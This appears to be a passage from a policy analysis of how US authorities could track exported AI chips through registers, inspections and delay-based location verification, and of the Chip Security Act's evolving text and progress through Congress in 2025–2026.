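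Some chips would never be in the register, including any that smugglers exported before it began and any that a plant made for a front company acting for a Chinese company. An inspector who checks a site against the register will notice if listed chips are missing, but may not think to look for unlisted ones. Inspectors should therefore also record every unlisted chip they see and ask where it came from.

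Finally, even a complete and honest count can't show who is using the chips, since the owner may be renting them out. Chips that BIS has licensed for sale to China would have to be counted there, and the count would provide little information about military use. Tang and Tran expect it to be very difficult to verify how buyers in China intend to use the chips, because shell companies can hide who benefits and the line between civilian and military work is unclear.

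### Iraq's undeclared program

Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program showed that inspecting the buildings a country declares can't reveal what is happening in buildings the inspectors don't know about. Iraq had declared certain nuclear material and buildings to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors checked them regularly while the secret work continued. Inspectors uncovered the program only after the 1991 Gulf War.

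The agency later began to assess each country as a whole. It now uses a broad range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities to adjust its inspections. Avellar and Grunewald recommend something similar for chips, with inspections as one part of a wider system.

Chip inspectors' advantage, that they can detect a shortage without finding the missing chips, could extend to the whole world. A country can mine uranium without telling anyone, so the agency could not assume that it knew about all the material Iraq might use. Nobody can make an Nvidia chip in secret, because Nvidia orders every one from a handful of plants. If a register began at those plants, BIS could draw up a global account:

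*chips made = chips at known sites + chips in transit + chips destroyed + missing chips*

Suppose Nvidia had made five million chips of one model. BIS could locate 4.8 million, another 50,000 were in transit, and 50,000 had been scrapped. The remaining 100,000 would be unaccounted for. BIS could then trace their last recorded holders and decide which companies should get no more chips.

BIS could not tell from the account where the missing chips were. To find them, it could compare customs records between countries, as the analysis of Malaysian server exports did, or look for buildings that use as much electricity as a data center but don't appear in the register. Informants could also help. Inspectors can't follow up such leads in China without Beijing's permission, so leads there would be most useful for identifying suppliers in other countries.

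## Location checks built into the chips

In *delay-based location verification*, a distant server queries a chip over a network and uses the response time to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. The server can do this every day, whereas a site visit shows where chips are on only one day, and inspectors would rarely reach the smallest sites.

### Timing a reply

Advanced AI chips already contain a unique secret key, which they use to prove their identity in a process called *attestation*. The chip uses its key to produce a digital signature, which anyone with the matching public key can confirm without learning the secret. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could carry a genuine serial number on a sticker, but they could not have produced a signature. Attestation alone doesn't show where the chip is, because a signature from China looks the same as one from Singapore.

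Timing the reply supplies the missing information:

1. A *landmark server* at a known place sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
3. The chip sends the signed number back.
4. The server confirms the signature and records how long the exchange took.

The number has to be new each time, or an operator could record one reply and play it back later from another machine.

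Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in the glass of a fiber-optic cable. The signal has to go out and back, so:

*greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

Suppose a buyer declares that a chip is in Singapore, where there is a landmark server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away, and Hong Kong about 2,600 km.

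| Round trip | Greatest distance from Singapore | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | Singapore or nearby parts of Malaysia and Indonesia |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Also Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Also Hong Kong, but not Shanghai or Beijing |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | Also Shanghai or Beijing |

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply proves almost nothing, because it could come from a chip in Beijing or from one in Singapore on a congested network. Indirect cable routes and the time the chip needs to sign its reply also add delay. These delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is, so the server can send many requests and use the fastest reply.

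A smuggler might leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to forward each location check to the chip in Hong Kong. Forwarding would take at least 26 milliseconds by fiber, and 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum, so a limit of 10 milliseconds would detect it.

The test is harder to apply near the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 140 km from it, so a server there would have to receive a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary network delays could easily push the reply past that limit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmark servers near places with a high risk of diversion.

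Enforcing export controls usually requires knowing only which country a chip is in. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, wanted only a country-level location when he first proposed tracking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses similar tracking to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to the same report.

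### What exists so far

Developers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that the firmware (the basic software that runs inside the chip) would cost less than $1 million to develop, and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip if they covered a million chips. Site visits might cost about the same, but the servers could check every chip daily. The estimate leaves out the cost of investigating chips that don't respond.

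Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "high" for effectiveness and "not invasive", and none of the other location checks they assess gets both ratings. But a prototype shows only that a chip can respond to a timed request, not how often the system would raise false alarms across hundreds of data centers or how well it would work against a determined smuggler.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that customers could install to monitor their chips. Nvidia confirmed that it was also developing location checks based on delays in communication with its servers, starting with Blackwell chips. Nvidia told Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's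 Doubts* (2026).

Customers who volunteer to report their chips' location are unlikely to be smugglers, so an opt-in tool has little value for enforcement. Nvidia's later decision to require it for foreign cloud companies is therefore a substantial change. But the requirement doesn't cover companies that buy chips, or claim to buy them, for their own use.

Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, so it would have a reason to make the system less sensitive, just as it would have reasons not to find violations in an audit. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by receiving the raw results directly or by having an independent company run the landmark servers.

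### Chips that don't answer

A chip can't respond to a location check unless it is powered on and connected. Smugglers can divert it during shipping or from a warehouse without the landmark servers detecting the diversion, and they can keep it disconnected once it reaches China. The check therefore works only if BIS knows which chips should be responding and investigates when one hasn't responded for a long time. That requires the kind of register described earlier and a deadline for connecting each chip.

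The $510 million of Super Micro servers had allegedly left for China by mid-May 2025. If the buyer had been required to bring each server online within 30 days, their failure to report in would have been obvious by about mid-June, two months before the company's audit.

Honest owners also have silent chips, because some chips are broken, some are waiting for electricity or cooling, and some are on networks that the owner deliberately keeps off the internet. A data center in Johor with 10,000 chips, for example, would replace about 45 a year at the 0.45 percent annual rate that an American supercomputing center reported. A few dozen silent chips would be normal there, but 3,000 would justify a visit the same week.

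Avellar and Grunewald would use timed replies as the first line of detection, and an anomaly would lead to a video inspection or a visit. The combination would be especially useful for small sites, because a landmark server can query a site of 100 chips as easily as one of 50,000.

Smugglers could also attack the measurement. Avellar and Grunewald describe three general weaknesses:

- An operator can slow its replies to hide where a chip is. This can't make a distant chip look near, so BIS can respond by treating persistently slow chips like silent ones.
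- An unusually fast private connection can make a chip seem closer than it would over the public internet. BIS can protect against this by basing its limits on the speed of light instead of on typical network speeds.
- Someone who takes control of a landmark server can falsify the measurements themselves. Comparing results from several independently run servers would make this harder.

The method also depends on the key staying secret. If someone copied the key out of a chip, another device in Singapore could respond in its place. Even a genuine reply, like a count of chips, can't show who is using the chip.

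Most chips already smuggled into China would not respond to location checks either. Nvidia could offer the new firmware for older chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

### The Chip Security Act

Since May 2025, Congress has been considering a bill to make such checks compulsory. The original House version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required exported AI chips to have mechanisms for verifying their location. It allowed any technique that was "feasible and appropriate" when the bill became law. Lawmakers have since loosened the requirement.

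Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the first version with the one that a House committee approved in March 2026. The bill's sponsor then offered another version as an addition to the annual defense bill, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The main changes were:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted the chip | Same as March |
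| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Extent of the duty | Feasible techniques | As far as practicable | As far as the Commerce Secretary's own report recommends |
| Reporting failed checks to BIS | Required | Required | Optional |

Under the June text, a mechanism doesn't have to be inside the chip. A timed reply to a landmark server would qualify, as would periodic audits of the site or periodic statements from an American company (or another that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable) that it can account for all its chips. The Secretary could accept any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

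This makes the bill goal-based in one respect, since Congress would state what the method must achieve and let the Commerce Department choose it. But the department could then tell exporters which technique to use, which for them would be a rule rather than a goal. Because the goal concerns detection, a seller that used an approved mechanism would not have broken this requirement if someone smuggled the chips anyway.

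The bill doesn't define "reliable" with a number, so the standard is weak. A daily signed reply and a yearly visit announced in advance might both qualify. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which is a serious flaw given the alleged staging of dummy servers. BIS could instead write a measurable requirement, such as "Each month, at least 98 percent of the chips delivered to the site must answer a landmark server within 10 milliseconds, and the operator must show an inspector the rest." Operators could still choose their own network and equipment, and it would be clear whether they had met the requirement.

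The June text also excludes chips in the United States, so it would not have covered the chips in Operation Gatekeeper while they were in Texas. It doesn't direct the department to require hardware changes. It would allow but not require the department to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who is using it. The department could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies, other export powers had failed to deal with foreign competition, and the waiver served national security.

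If the June text became law at the end of 2026, the first requirements could come as late as the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms could come as late as the end of 2030, because the department would have two years to assess them and another two to require them.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that under the March version of the bill, BIS would need ten more employees and $12 million through 2031 to write rules, process licenses and find unlicensed exporters. Given BIS's record of unfinished inspections, ten people may be too few if thousands of chips stop reporting their locations.

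### Progress through Congress

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) would have added the bill to that year's defense package, but the bill did not become law. The Super Micro indictment gave it new urgency. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after the case became public (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

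In July lawmakers moved to include it in the new defense bill, along with a measure that would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and another that would push allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. The House passed its version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, a week after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version, mainly over the war in Iran (Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

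Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The measures needed only his approval to be added to the defense bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. On December 8 a senior House Republican released the text of the combined bill, which was not yet law. The bill would add new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. It would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and direct the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access.

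### Can it work, and would buyers accept it?

FDD Action (2026), which supports location checks, argues that BIS is too small to keep up with diversion unless technology enables companies to detect and report it. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, points to the H100 prototypes and notes that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use. It also says Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

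The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations want someone to validate the technology worldwide first. The Center for AI Safety calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test a system worldwide before deploying it. A trial in one or two countries would be a reasonable answer to both sides. BIS could measure how many chips stop responding even though they haven't been diverted, and fix these false alarms before extending the requirement.

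Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia seems to weaken the claim that the checks are infeasible. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster cosponsors the bill, and he says Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Still, its decision to make foreign cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence suggests it considers at least some location reporting practical.

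Security is a more serious objection. Any new way to communicate with a chip gives hackers another target, and a flaw in shared firmware could affect millions of chips at once. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that back doors (hidden ways into a system) and kill switches (ways to disable a system remotely) would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

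The strength of this objection depends on what the mechanism can do. A chip that only signs a random number needn't give the server access to its owner's data or the power to turn the chip off. A kill switch would be far more dangerous, because a hacker or a hostile official could use it to shut down computers at a hospital or bank. The June text says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside an approved area) or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

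Foster wants to go further. In May 2025 Reuters reported that he planned to stop chips from starting up without a proper license. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and a system would verify the license before the chip could connect. This could make a smuggled chip useless rather than just suspicious, but every honest owner would also depend on the licensing system working. Reber's warning applies much more strongly to this plan than to a timed reply.

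Foreign buyers may distrust even a harmless check, because they can't easily confirm that it does only what Nvidia claims. China has encouraged that distrust. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A year later Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip measures to the defense bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

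Buyers outside China would also have to give up a lot of performance to avoid the check. FDD Action quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap will grow to 17 times by 2027. If he is right, few companies would switch just to avoid a location check. The risk of buyers switching would grow if Chinese chips caught up, or if Washington later used the channel built for location checks to turn chips off.

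### Offering easier licenses in return

Location checks need not apply to every exported chip. BIS could require them as a license condition where the risk of diversion is high, or offer faster licensing to buyers that accept them. According to the 2025 bill, better detection could allow more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. The June text would require the Commerce Secretary to recommend ways to do this.

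Suppose 100 companies in Malaysia apply for licenses and two of them are fronts for smugglers. If 90 of the 98 honest companies accept location checks and both fronts refuse, only ten applications remain for ordinary review, and a fifth of them come from fronts. BIS could examine those ten much more closely than it could examine all 100.

A front company might also accept the offer, planning to divert the chips later. It would get its first delivery faster, but those chips would soon stop responding to location checks, and BIS could refuse the second delivery. BIS could limit the loss by keeping the first delivery small and releasing the rest only after those chips had responded from the declared site. An owner with a good reason to stay offline could choose surprise inspections instead.
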